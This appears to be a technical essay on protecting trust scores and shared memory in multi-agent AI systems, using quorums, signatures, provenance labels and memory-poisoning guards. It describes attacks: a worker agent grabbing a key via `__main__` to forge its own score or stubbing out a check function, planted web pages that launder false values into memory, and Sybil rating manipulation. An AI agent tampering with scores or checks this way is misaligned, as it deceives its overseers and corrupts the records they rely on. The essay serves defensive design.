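Some recent agent systems use these methods, but they don't all protect the same thing. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory in which each writer signs every field of an entry with its own private key. A Merkle tree in the Certificate Transparency format records the hashes of the entries. Ouyang and Hou tested it against three kinds of attack on an agent's memory, using a script instead of a live language model so that every run was the same.

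Signatures and the tree stopped one of the three attacks. In the hardest attack, the attacker places fragments of a malicious instruction in outside documents and never writes to the memory. The agent puts the fragments together when it summarises the documents, and signs the summary with its own valid key.

The full system stopped all three attacks. It also records which older entries influenced each new one, and it blocks a sensitive action if a strong enough line of influence leads back to an outside source. Influence is hard to estimate, however. In one test schedule, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker, so the fifth has a weight of only about 0.22. A system that ignores links below 0.3 would stop tracing influence there. In a further test with a live model, set up to be easy to attack, signatures and the tree failed in all six banking scenarios, while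 the full system failed in none. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit keeps a trust score from 0 to 1,000 for each agent and revokes agents that fall below 300 by default. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, an ordinary function call sets the score:

```python
await registry.update_trust_score("did:mesh:analyst-001", new_score=720)
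```

The call has no signature or tag and doesn't identify the caller. The toolkit uses cryptographic keys for agents' identities, and it protects its audit log with a hash chain, a Merkle tree and, in the version that writes to a file, an HMAC on each entry. As the tutorial presents it, the log is tamper-evident, but the score can be changed as easily as an entry in a dictionary.

The log doesn't protect the score indirectly either. When a program decides whether an agent may act, it uses the current score without checking it against the log. A score change is logged only if the developer adds a separate line of code to record the old and new values. Microsoft recommends always doing this, but the example that combines all the components updates the score and logs only the agent's tool call. Another example calculates the "old" score by subtracting 5 from the new one. Someone could raise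 an agent's score from 620 to 910 without the change appearing in the log, and the log would still be valid.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a proposed internet standard, describes an identity document for agents that includes a trust score between 0 and 1 and the time when an issuer calculated it. The issuer's signature covers both. A program that receives the document must check the signature, the score's range and age, and whether it accepts that issuer. The proposal is an early draft by one author and expires on 30 December 2026.

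The draft recommends age limits ranging from 24 hours for reading data to one minute for delegating a task with elevated authority and 30 seconds for payments. These limits are necessary because a signature can't stop a rollback. An old document that nobody has altered still has a valid signature, although the draft claims at one point that replaying a score would invalidate it. Its security section rightly relies on the age check instead, but that check still leaves a gap. Under the one-minute limit, if the issuer lowered Worker's score 20 seconds ago, Worker can keep showing a document from 40 seconds ago for another 20 seconds. Hood also concedes that the protocol can't protect anyone from a compromised issuer, which can sign any score.

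### A key within reach of the agents

All these designs assume that the attacker doesn't have the key. In the program with one dictionary and three agents, Worker's code can simply take it:

```python
import __main__

entry["value"] = 0.91
entry["tag"] = tag(__main__.grader_key, entry)
```

This works if the main program keeps the key in an ordinary variable, and introspection will often find one stored less obviously. The tag on the false score is then valid in every respect. Switching to signatures doesn't help, because Grader's private key is in the same memory. Worker may not even need a key. If Router calls a function named `check` in the main program, Worker can replace it:

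```python
__main__.check = lambda key, entry: True
```

A serious objection to the view that every change should be detectable is that code that can change a dictionary in its own process, for example to make a router accept anything, can usually change the evidence too. Adding an HMAC inside that process makes accidental changes easier to notice but does almost nothing against an agent that runs code and means to cheat.

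This objection applies to several published designs. Ouyang and Hou keep the writers' keys in the process that runs the agent and assume that no attacker can alter that process. The assumption is reasonable if agents act only through tools, but much weaker if they run their own code in that process. The Microsoft tutorial passes the log's secret key as a plain value in the program that writes the log.

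The easiest remedy is to run the agents in separate processes, which is also what keeps Grader's database password from Worker. Grader's process holds the private key, and Router's holds the public key and the code that checks signatures. The processes also need different user accounts, because processes under the same account can often read each other's files, including the one from which Grader loads its key. If agents act only through tools, the surrounding program can hold the key, as long as it gives them no tool that signs whatever entry they supply.

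Another option is a key management service, which keeps the key on separate, protected machines and computes tags on request. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends an HMAC backed by such a service on every memory read, along with a history that programs can only add to. It places the HMAC at the fourth of five maturity levels, so the HMAC isn't meant as a starting point. Nobody can copy the key out of the service, but any process with permission to create tags can request a tag for the value 0.91. The owner should therefore let Grader's process create tags and Router's only check them.

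Special hardware can also isolate the key from the operating system. Ouyang and Hou mention this as an extension but did not include it in their main tests. It would stop a machine administrator from reading the key, but the hardware would still sign a false score if Grader submitted one.

If the key has to stay on an exposed machine, the program can still protect earlier entries. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one, while an auditor elsewhere keeps the original and can work out every later key. An attacker who breaks in at entry 100 can forge entries from then on but can't rewrite the first 99, because nobody can run the hash backwards. The attacker can still cut entries off the end and leave a shorter record in which every tag is valid, and nobody will notice unless they know how many entries there were. But the attacker can't add valid entries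 after the cut, because the program has erased the key they would need.

So the latest head or sequence number, like the key, needs to be kept somewhere safe. This is much easier because it doesn't have to be secret. Grader could email it to the owner every hour. Worker would then have to alter a message on a different system to hide the deletion of a score from an earlier hour.

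## The view that no single keeper should be trusted

Emailing the latest fingerprint to the owner works for a team with one owner whom everybody trusts. But suppose Worker belongs to a software contractor, Grader to a testing firm and Router to a customer. If the contractor runs the store that holds the scores, the score service gives the customer little protection, because the contractor can rewrite the service or edit the files on its disk.

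Tomašev and colleagues expect such arrangements in future economies of agents, where each agent may act for a different person or organisation with objectives that the others don't know. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, add that such agents can't count on having a common identity provider, audit mechanism or reputation system.

Signatures stop the contractor from inventing a score in Grader's name, but not from discarding Worker's new score of 0.62 and serving the old, signed 0.71. Designers who worry about this give copies of the scores to several keepers, run by different parties, and choose rules for reading and writing them that still work if a few keepers cheat.

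### Why three participants can't cope with one liar

The number of keepers a team needs follows from a problem in the design of reliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers components that fail by sending conflicting information to different parts of a system. It illustrates the problem with generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. Engineers now use the term "Byzantine fault" for a failure in which a component may behave in any way at all, including giving different false information to different parties.

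Applied to the team, the problem has two conditions. When Grader sends out a score, all honest recipients must settle on the same number. If Grader is honest, that number must be the one it sent. With three participants and no signatures, one liar is enough to make this impossible. Suppose Grader reports to Router and Auditor, who then compare what they received:

| Who lies | Grader sends Router | Grader sends Auditor | Auditor tells Router it received |
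|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Grader | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Router receives the same two messages in both cases. In the first, Grader is honest, so Router must use 0.62, and because it can't tell the cases apart, it must also use 0.62 in the second. By the same reasoning, Auditor must trust what Grader sent it directly and use 0.91. Two honest participants then hold different scores. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, since plausible proofs in the field have often turned out wrong, but a rigorous proof confirms this one.

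The result extends to larger groups. If six participants could cope with two liars, then three computers could cope with one liar by each simulating two participants, which is impossible. In general, a group of n participants can tolerate f faulty members without signatures only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four participants are enough to tolerate one liar. Grader sends its score to Router, Auditor and Helper, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the median of its three numbers. If Grader is honest and Helper lies, Router has 0.62, 0.62 and perhaps 0.91, and settles on 0.62. If Grader is the liar and sends 0.62 to one, 0.70 to another and 0.91 to the third, they all end up with the same three numbers and settle on 0.70. This takes nine messages. With seven participants and two liars, the same method takes 156 messages, because each participant also has to relay what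 the others relayed.

A team can't get below the limit by accepting scores that are only close. Lamport and colleagues proved that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another face the same limit. Signatures, however, let three participants cope with one liar. If Auditor can show Router a 0.91 that Grader signed, and Router holds a 0.62 that Grader also signed, both know that Grader lied and can apply the same fallback rule. If Auditor is the liar, it can't show Grader's signature on the false score.

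### Four keepers or five

Storage needs more participants than that, even with signatures. The generals' methods assume that a recipient can tell when a message is missing, but on a real network a silent keeper may be dishonest, broken or just slow. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) assumes no limit on delays, so Router can't wait for every keeper to reply, because one that never answers would block it forever.

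They therefore let a read or a write finish once it has reached a quorum, a set of keepers large enough to act for all of them. Two quorums of size q among n keepers have at least 2q − n keepers in common. The sizes must be large enough for this overlap to carry Grader's latest score to Router, and small enough that one silent keeper can't stop the work. For one faulty keeper, these are the smallest arrangements that do both:

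| | Signed scores | Unsigned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers | 4 | 5 |
| Quorum | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest overlap | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 |
| Honest keepers in the overlap | at least 1 | at least 2 |

In the signed case, all four keepers start with Worker's 0.71 as entry 2. Grader signs 0.62 as entry 3 and sends it to everyone. Keepers 1, 2 and 3 acknowledge it, which completes the write, but the message to Keeper 4 is delayed. Router then hears from Keepers 2, 3 and 4. Keeper 2 returns 0.62, Keeper 3 dishonestly returns the old 0.71, and Keeper 4 returns 0.71 because it hasn't received entry 3. Router checks the signatures, so Keeper 3 can't pass off a forged entry 4. Router then takes the valid entry with the highest number, which is Grader's 0.62. One reply containing entry 3 is enough, even though 0.71 would win a majority vote.

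Without signatures, a dishonest keeper can invent an entry. Suppose Grader's 0.62 has reached Keepers 1 to 4 of five, and Router gets replies from Keepers 2 to 5. Keepers 2 and 3 return 0.62 as entry 3, Keeper 4 invents a 0.91 and calls it entry 4, and Keeper 5 returns the old 0.71. Router ignores anything that only one keeper reports, since that keeper could be the dishonest one, and is left with 0.62.

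Either arrangement would fail with one fewer keeper. With three keepers and signed scores, a quorum can have only two members if the team is to keep working when one keeper is silent. Two such quorums may share only one keeper, which may be the dishonest one. With four keepers and unsigned scores, Router might get 0.62 from one keeper and 0.91 from another, with no way to choose between them. In general, tolerating f dishonest keepers requires more than 3f keepers if scores are signed and more than 4f if they are not, so tolerating two requires at least seven and nine keepers, respectively.

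The rules so far assume that Grader sends every keeper the same score. A dishonest Grader could send 0.62 to some keepers and 0.91 to others as entry 3. To prevent both from being stored, Malkhi and Reiter use the larger, unsigned arrangement and have the keepers repeat to one another what they received. A keeper stores a score only after enough of the quorum has confirmed it. An honest keeper repeats only one score per entry number, and any two quorums share an honest keeper, so the two scores can't both become entry 3. But if Grader sends 0.91 to every keeper, they all store it. As Lamport and colleagues wrote of faulty sensors, agreement ensures only that all parts of the system use the same input, which may be meaningless.

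### Keepers that fail together

With these numbers, the scores are safe only if no more than f keepers fail. Suppose each of four keepers has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, two or more keepers fail in the same month about 0.06% of the time. If all four always fail together from a shared cause, the chance is 1%, and the team is no safer than with a single keeper.

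Malkhi and Reiter pointed out that an attacker who captures one server may well capture others under the same administration or with identical hardware and software. Their remedy is to list the groups of servers that might fail together and count each group as one keeper. Four keepers with signed scores are then too few if one company runs two of them, because the four count as only three.

The same reasoning assumes that keepers fail independently, which may not hold when the keepers are agents. If all four run on copies of one language model with similar instructions, a text that persuades one copy to discard Grader's update may well persuade the others. In the worst case, four keepers are no safer than one. This is an inference from how such models work, not a measured failure rate, but a designer who assumes independence should have a reason to do so.

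A keeper doesn't need a language model, however. It has to check a signature, compare two entry numbers and store the later entry. Ordinary deterministic code can do this in a few lines, and it treats an instruction hidden in a score's text field as plain text. Copies of the same code share its bugs, so one malformed entry might crash all of them. But the job is small enough for each owner to write its own version, so that they don't all make the same mistake.

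### Ledgers and two-party records

Quorums also need a fixed list of keepers. Otherwise, the contractor could add ten keepers of its own and control the result. A public blockchain has no such list. Anyone may keep a copy of the record, and the system makes influence over it expensive, for example by requiring those who approve new entries to deposit money they can lose by cheating. The network groups entries into blocks and links the blocks in a hash chain.

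For agents with different owners, Zhu and colleagues see a blockchain's main benefit as a common record of identities, permissions and reputation updates that every organisation can check. Smart contracts can also hold a payment until the agreed conditions are met. The drawbacks are that Grader must pay a fee for every score, wait for the network to include it and reveal it to everybody. Designers usually keep long documents elsewhere and put only a hash and a link on the blockchain. Zhu and colleagues concede that a blockchain can't determine whether a model reasoned correctly or whether the information it retrieved was true.

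A lighter-weight design has no common record. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), a draft internet standard that expires on 11 December 2026, gives each agent its own hash chain. Each interaction between two agents adds a signed entry to both chains. For example, Router might propose the entry "Worker completed job 17", and Worker signs an exact copy. If Worker later drops the entry from its chain, Router still has Worker's signature. If Worker shows different versions of its chain to different audiences, anyone who finds two different entries with the same number can prove it, and Worker's trust score falls to zero.

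The draft computes that score by multiplying three factors:

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Integrity is the fraction of the agent's chain that passes the checks before the first error. Diversity rises with the number of partners and reaches its maximum at five. Connectivity measures how strongly the agent's dealings link it to a few trusted "seed" agents. An agent with no such link scores zero, so the contractor can't build a reputation through a Sybil attack, that is, by creating a hundred identities that sign entries for one another.

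One weakness of the formula for Router's purposes is that it counts dealings without considering how well they went, so a bad worker with many customers scores as high as a good one. The scale also seems wrong. Connectivity starts from a number between 0 and 1, which the default settings divide by 3, so only the seeds could score above about 0.33 and Router would refuse everyone else. The seeds also bring back a trusted party, since whoever chooses them decides where trust starts. Iftode acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a seed can pass trust to fake identities.

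### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and it is already heavily used. One registry gives each agent an identity and a link to a description of its services. Another stores ratings, which any account except the agent's owner or operator may submit. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work.

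For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating entry on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. They also collected the linked files, the fees, and payments to agents. The registry for independent checks wasn't running yet. The data cover 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

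The contract that stores the ratings can also average them, and it uses a plain mean. A rating may be any number up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one more rating of this size moves the mean to any target τ:

(n + 1)τ − nm

Suppose Worker has 20 ratings that average 62 out of 100. A single rating of 671 (21 × 91 − 20 × 62) raises the average to 91. A long record gives little protection. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

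Capping ratings at 100 makes the attack slower but doesn't stop it. Six false ratings of 100 would lift Worker from 62 to just over 70, Router's threshold on this scale. Most real agents have fewer ratings than that and are easier to move. Among the tags that use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach 90. The price of a reputation was therefore the fee for one record:

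| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The averages can mislead even without an attacker. The standard lets developers choose what a rating measures, so some accounts used the rating field to record an agent's revenue in dollars. An agent with ratings of 80 and 90 and a revenue entry of 1,600 has an average of 590.

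The rule against rating one's own agent is also easy to evade, because an owner can open a second account. To look for such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and flagged reviewers with a common source. A common source suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people may get their first coins from the same exchange. The largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of a program than of separate customers. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

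The standard's defenders can reply that it never presented the plain mean as a measure of trust. It includes a warning that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and it requires callers to specify which reviewers to count. But the services that were supposed to identify reliable reviewers don't exist yet. The sums at stake were also small. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, which is 259 times the cost of an attack but hardly worth an attacker's time. Xiong and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone lost money.

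None of these attacks alters an existing entry. The ledger preserved every rating as submitted, but the averages were still worthless to an agent deciding whom to trust.

Xiong and colleagues propose six repairs, which they have not built or tested:

- Apply one standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
- Give each kind of rating a fixed unit and range, and average only ratings of the same kind.
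- Replace the plain mean with a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make influence cost more as the value at stake rises, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
- Group accounts with a common source of funds and cap each group's influence.

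The median would offer little protection alone. It resists manipulation until about half the ratings are false, but agents on Base had an average of only 4.3 ratings each. Five false ratings would outnumber those and cost less than two cents. Proof of payment is also weak, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second account and lose only the fees. The deposits and group limits therefore matter most, and the group limits depend on identifying which accounts belong together.

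The rating service Cairn uses arithmetic to limit the harm from unfair ratings, but every agent that relies on it still has to trust a single keeper. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cairn starts every agent at 0.5 and limits the effect of each rating, so that one rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458. In simulations, the scores stayed accurate while most raters were honest. But as raters who marked every peer down approached half of the total, the service came to condemn nearly all the honest agents. Cairn's operator can limit fake raters because it issues the keys needed to submit ratings, but it also keeps the only log.

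## The view that an intact record can still be false

Some designers think the main danger for a team of agents is that values may already be misleading when their authors submit them, which is what spoiled ERC-8004's averages.

Suppose Grader searches for background while reviewing Worker's output and finds a web page planted by an outsider. The page describes an independent audit in which Worker passed 91% of its checks. The audit never happened, but Grader relies on the page and records a score of 0.91 when the work deserves 0.62. Grader has permission to set scores and gives the right version number. Its signature is valid, the hash chain is unbroken, and if four keepers hold copies, the copies match. Router reads exactly what Grader wrote and gives Worker the job.

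Permissions and signatures deal with who wrote a value, but the problem here is where the writer got it. Of the designs so far, PerMIT comes closest to addressing this, because someone must confirm untrusted values at its gate before a sensitive tool uses them. Other proposals try to reduce the number of confirmations.

### How false values get into memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later decisions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes three routes. In direct injection, a malicious agent writes falsehoods directly to shared memory, and may give itself away by writing unusually often or contradicting established facts. In indirect injection, an honest agent reads malicious outside material and stores the result as if it were reliable, as Grader did. In gradual erosion, an agent earns trust by behaving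 well for a long time, then starts writing falsehoods. Bhardwaj considers this last route the hardest to detect.

Access control stops a direct injection if the agent has no permission to write, but it doesn't help with the other two. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can succeed without controlling the model or the memory store, as long as untrusted text is saved and a trusted component later retrieves it and acts on it. Filtering the current prompt comes too late because the falsehood is already stored.

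Storing memory on the user's own computer, as SuperLocalMemory does, gives only limited protection against false records. Bhardwaj argues that local storage removes the danger of remote agents writing to the memory, but Grader would find the web page through its own browsing, and the write would be local.

### Keeping the source attached to the value

One remedy is to store each value with its provenance, so that Router can tell a score based on tests from one based on a web page. Ding and colleagues describe a stored item as a value with seven further fields, including its source, who may use it, and what permits it to influence an action. They found that most memory systems explicitly represent only the value.

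They also propose five invariants, rules that should hold however often agents copy, summarise or update an item. Three of them bear on a false score:

- **Authority.** An item may influence an action only while a current permission covers it. The permission may narrow over time but never silently widen.
- **Provenance.** A summary may shorten an item but must keep enough of its source for someone to verify and correct it later.
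- **Scope.** An item may not silently spread to users, tasks or agents beyond those it was recorded for.

Grader's 0.91 breaks the authority rule because nobody authorized using the web page to help decide who gets work. It breaks the provenance rule if Grader stores the number without the page's address. If Grader wrote the note as background for one job, using it as Worker's general score breaks the scope rule.

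Few systems enforce these rules. Of the 435 works in the survey, 153 deal with provenance and 72 with authority. These counts measure what researchers write about, and enforcement is rarer. Ding and colleagues credit a handful of systems from 2026 with enforcing rules when a memory is written. One, by Joshi and colleagues, stores the source evidence first and derives facts from it only after validation. Enforcement of scope is weaker. Popular designs that automatically link related notes can connect records across scopes, and researchers more often measure leaks of private data than enforce limits on its use. Consumer assistants generally let people inspect and delete memories, but rarely show what a derived memory came from.

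A pilot test suggests why ordinary stores perform badly. Ding and colleagues ran seven systems through nine sequences of events, such as a withdrawn permission or a poisoned tool result, and counted how many of 15 duties each performed. A program written to follow the rules performed all 15, and a system with no memory performed none. Three stores that kept the original text performed 7 each, whether they retrieved the latest entries, the most similar ones or everything. A model could work out from the stored text whether a value had been deleted, but not which version of a permission was in force, because no field recorded it. Two systems that reduced events to short facts performed 4 and 3, because the reduction discarded the structure.

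The perfect score means little because that program applies the same rules the test checks. Ding and colleagues also didn't add the missing fields to the weaker systems, so the pilot can't show whether better records would have been enough.

### Authority that a summary can't raise

A source label is of little use if copying removes it. Grader might summarise the planted page in its own words and save the summary, which would look like Grader's own note. A trusted search tool might return the page from the team's document store, so that it seems to come from the tool. Or an outsider might plant several pages that agree with one another. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls all of these laundering, because each hides the content's untrusted origin even though no trusted party has vouched for it.

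Louck ranks authority in three levels, untrusted < agent < trusted. Let D(x) be the level that a defence assigns to item x, and let τ be any series of laundering steps. A defence is non-malleable if, for every x and τ:

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

So no amount of laundering may raise an item's level. A defence that judges by wording fails this test, because a summary can change the wording. One that follows recorded links between items fails if a summary can drop the link. Louck's design works from origin instead:

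1. When an item enters memory, a monitor outside the language model labels it by the channel it came through and ignores what it says about itself. Items from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions, an agent's own notes may only inform, and outside material may do neither.
2. Anything derived from untrusted material is untrusted too. This includes the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.
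3. Before a consequential action such as a payment, the monitor checks the value on which it depends. If untrusted items pushed that value, the action needs support from two independent trusted sources or a one-time approval from the user. The approval covers that exact action and value, so nobody can swap in another payee afterwards.
4. The monitor adds each decision to a hash chain.

Unlike Biba's low-water mark policy, this design lowers only the notes that Grader derives from the page, not Grader itself.

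Louck tested the design against simplified versions of rival defences, using eight language models in made-up tasks from fields such as finance, travel and healthcare. The table gives pooled results. "Laundered" is the average over the three kinds of laundering, and the last column covers legitimate actions that trusted sources support:

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Legitimate action allowed |
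|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Following links to sources | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Labels within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Labels bound to origin | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The origin-bound design let through none of 192 attacks of each kind, which puts the true rate below about 2% for attacks like these. But Louck wrote the rules for the rival defences. The content rule accepts any value stated in two items, and the single-session rule treats everything in memory as clean, so it scores the same as no defence. The zeros in the last row also follow from that row's rule if the labels are right. The table is therefore better evidence for the theory than for how the published rivals would perform. A model-checking program verified the theory for a case with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and Louck extends the result to larger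 cases partly by a hand argument.

Louck also ran a test that was fairer to content checking, in which a real language model rated each memory for malice and the defence blocked those rated above a threshold. When the threshold let every legitimate action through, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded. A threshold strict enough to cut that to 3.7% also blocked two-thirds of legitimate actions. Laundered and legitimate notes look too similar for any threshold to separate them.

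Requiring two trusted sources works only if the sources are independent. When Louck corrupted one source, no attack succeeded, but corrupting two independent sources let 67% of attacks succeed. When two sources depended on the same provider, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the monitor only counted source names, but none did if it detected the shared provider. For the team, this means Grader and Auditor count as one source if both have read the planted page.

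Scores fit this scheme less well than payments do. Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope, but if its rules were applied to Router, a submission from Worker that quotes a web page would be untrusted, and so would any score based on it, even an honest 0.62. Running tests on the submission with a program wouldn't help, because the program's output inherits the label of its input. Router would then need a person's approval for almost every job. A company registry and a bank can both confirm a payee's account number without reading the suspicious message, but nobody can judge Worker's output without reading it.

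The monitor also has to know which memory a value came from. But Grader might mark more generously after reading the page and give a number that appears nowhere on it. Louck acknowledges a gap like this, in which a model assembles a value in its own reasoning from several untrusted pieces.

### Checks at four points

MAPLE-Guard doesn't refuse everything that descends from an outside source. It estimates how risky each item looks and checks it again whenever it moves. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, who are not the team that studied ERC-8004, designed it for agents with private and shared memories. It has four gates:

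- **Writing.** The gate rejects entries that look like passwords or other secrets, quarantines risky ones, and adds a warning to doubtful ones.
- **Retrieval.** It filters what an agent is about to read, taking the agent's question into account.
- **Promotion.** It decides whether a private note may become shared, and applies its strictest limit here.
- **Reuse by another agent.** It checks that the item is still active and that the reader is within its scope.

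The risk estimate is a weighted sum of eight signals. The item's source and its recorded path through the system carry 44% of the weight. Most of the rest goes to suspicious wording, which the guard finds with fixed lists of phrases. The reputation of the agent that wrote the item carries 2%. After each task, the guard raises the trust level of the memories used if the team succeeded and lowers it if the team failed.

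The formula gives plain statements low risk scores. A sentence from an outside document that puts Worker's average at 0.91 has a source signal of 0.85 out of 1, but it contains no suspicious phrases, so its total risk is only about 0.25. That is below the limits for writing (0.50), retrieval (0.48) and promotion (0.34). A separate rule bars anything still marked "external" from promotion, but if Grader's summary has the weaker mark "unverified", it can become shared as long as it avoids the listed phrases and its stored trust and hazard values are acceptable.

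Xiong and colleagues tested the guard in five settings, each with its own attack. Teams of eight agents, three of them attackers, worked on 200 tasks for three rounds. The table shows the results for Gemma, one of two language models, averaged over three patterns of communication. "Damaged" is the share of honest agents' final outputs that drew on poisoned memory and were wrong. PIGuard is an existing filter for injected instructions, which the researchers adapted to screen retrieved memories.

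| Setting | Tasks solved: no defence / PIGuard / MAPLE-Guard | Damaged: no defence / PIGuard / MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 22.0% / 14.7% / 56.2% | 75.1% / 55.6% / 5.8% |
| Long user histories | 38.2% / 55.4% / 42.3% | 67.8% / 4.1% / 0.7% |
| Choosing app actions | 24.1% / 24.8% / 95.3% | 68.8% / 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 75.1% / 78.5% / 78.7% | 28.7% / 22.5% / 21.8% |
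| Tool use | 14.8% / 60.5% / 33.3% | 84.4% / 32.3% / 56.1% |

MAPLE-Guard reduced damage in every setting but did much worse than PIGuard on tool use. On long histories, it blocked more poison than PIGuard, but agents solved fewer tasks with it. With both guards, they solved 69.6%. The results for common-sense questions deserve less weight because the software for that setting used the known attackers' roles to fill in some of the guard's data.

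Checking at several points helped. In a separate experiment on app actions, the full guard solved 88.4% of tasks, compared with 65.0% for a version that used the same risk estimate only at retrieval. When researchers removed one gate at a time on long histories, using the other model, Qwen, removing the promotion gate increased damage the most, from 0.9% to 14.5%. This makes sense because a falsehood in shared memory can reach every agent. The benefit was much smaller in larger teams with random communication links. With 50 agents, the guard reduced damage only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

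The weakest part of the case is that the guard received feedback after each task from the benchmark's answer key, which showed whether the team had been right. A working team has no answer key, and would have little need for Grader if it did. When Xiong and colleagues removed the answer key from the guard's updates, the share of tasks solved fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, nearly as far as when they removed three of the four gates.

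### Trust scores for the writers

SuperLocalMemory gives a trust score to each agent rather than to each item the agent writes. The score rises with consistent writes and falls with contradictions, flagged content or sudden bursts of activity. An agent whose score drops below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

Bhardwaj tested this with ten agents that each performed 200 operations. Each agent's score was a Bayesian estimate, roughly the share of its operations so far that were good, and started at 0.667. The honest agents averaged 0.946, while an agent that wrote falsehoods throughout ended at 0.048. In a test of gradual erosion, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for 100. It ended at 0.249, low enough to lose its right to write. If good and bad operations had counted equally, it would have ended near 0.50 and kept that right, so bad operations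 presumably carried heavier penalties.

Bhardwaj also describes a different rule, under which agents start with full trust (1.0) and each signal moves the score less as signals accumulate. With the largest listed penalty, 0.03, the system would block a new agent only after about 27 flagged writes. After 100 harmless signals, blocking it would take about 53 flagged writes, assuming trust can't exceed 1, but a single false score is enough to cause Router to make a bad decision.

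A good track record is also little evidence of what happened when Grader encountered the planted page. Grader is honest and its trust score is high, and the score drops only if something later flags the 0.91. The contradiction signal might even count against an agent that corrects the value to 0.62, because once 0.91 is established, the correction contradicts the record.

A trust score is itself shared state, so the defence is circular. To decide whether to believe Worker's score, Router consults Grader's score, which is also kept in a store. Anyone who can edit that store can restore a discredited agent, and anyone who can generate false complaints can push Grader below 0.3 and silence it. MAPLE-Guard has a milder version of the problem. It keeps its trust in each writer in the running program's memory, so an agent's bad record is cleared when the program restarts and reloads its saved memories.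 That record had little influence anyway, because its weight is 2%.

### The reply from the defenders of storage

People who put storage first can answer that all these remedies depend on secure storage, because labels are stored data too. If Worker can change the source of the 0.91 from "web page" to "user", Louck's monitor will let Router act on it without asking for a second source. Louck states that every guarantee assumes correct labels, and Xiong and colleagues assume that nobody forges the guard's records. In an ordinary dictionary, a `source` field is no more reliable than the `writer` field, which Worker could fill in as it liked.

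This is right about what to do first. A team that can't protect a value can't protect the label beside it, so it should solve that problem before building elaborate rules on labels. The methods already exist, and signatures like MemLineage's can protect the label along with the value.

But a signature preserves a label even if the label was wrong from the start. If Grader lists its own sources, it may forget or omit the web page, and the signature will protect the incomplete list. The program that fetches the page therefore has to attach the label before Grader sees the text. Even then, a compromised tool on the trusted list would attach a correctly signed "trusted" label to a planted number. Louck's answer is to require a second source, which again raises the question of whether the sources are independent.

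### What a passed check establishes

The layers are easiest to compare on the planted 0.91, supposing that the fetching program labelled the page and nobody has changed the label:

| Layer | What a pass establishes | Result for the planted 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Grader may set this score | Passes |
| Signature and hash chain | Someone with Grader's key wrote it, and it hasn't changed since | Passes |
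| Origin label | No recorded source is untrusted, or trusted parties have backed the value | Fails, so Router waits for support |
| Risk estimate | The entry shows few known warning signs | Depends on its wording and marks |
| Writer's trust score | Grader has a good record | Passes |
| Fresh test of Worker | Worker performs this well on this test | Fails if the test is sound |

Only the fresh test measures Worker. The origin label stops this falsehood, but it would also stop a true score of 0.91 from the same page, and it would pass a mistake that Grader made using only trusted sources. It also can't prevent a grader from inflating a score without any prompting from outside text.

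Retesting a score takes about as much work as grading it did, so a team may only be able to retest a sample. If Auditor retests one score in ten, chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of missing a single planted score. If an outsider plants twenty, the chance that Auditor misses them all is only about 12%. These odds assume that Auditor recognises a false score when it retests one, which it may not if it has read the same page.

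## Do agents alter values they should leave alone?

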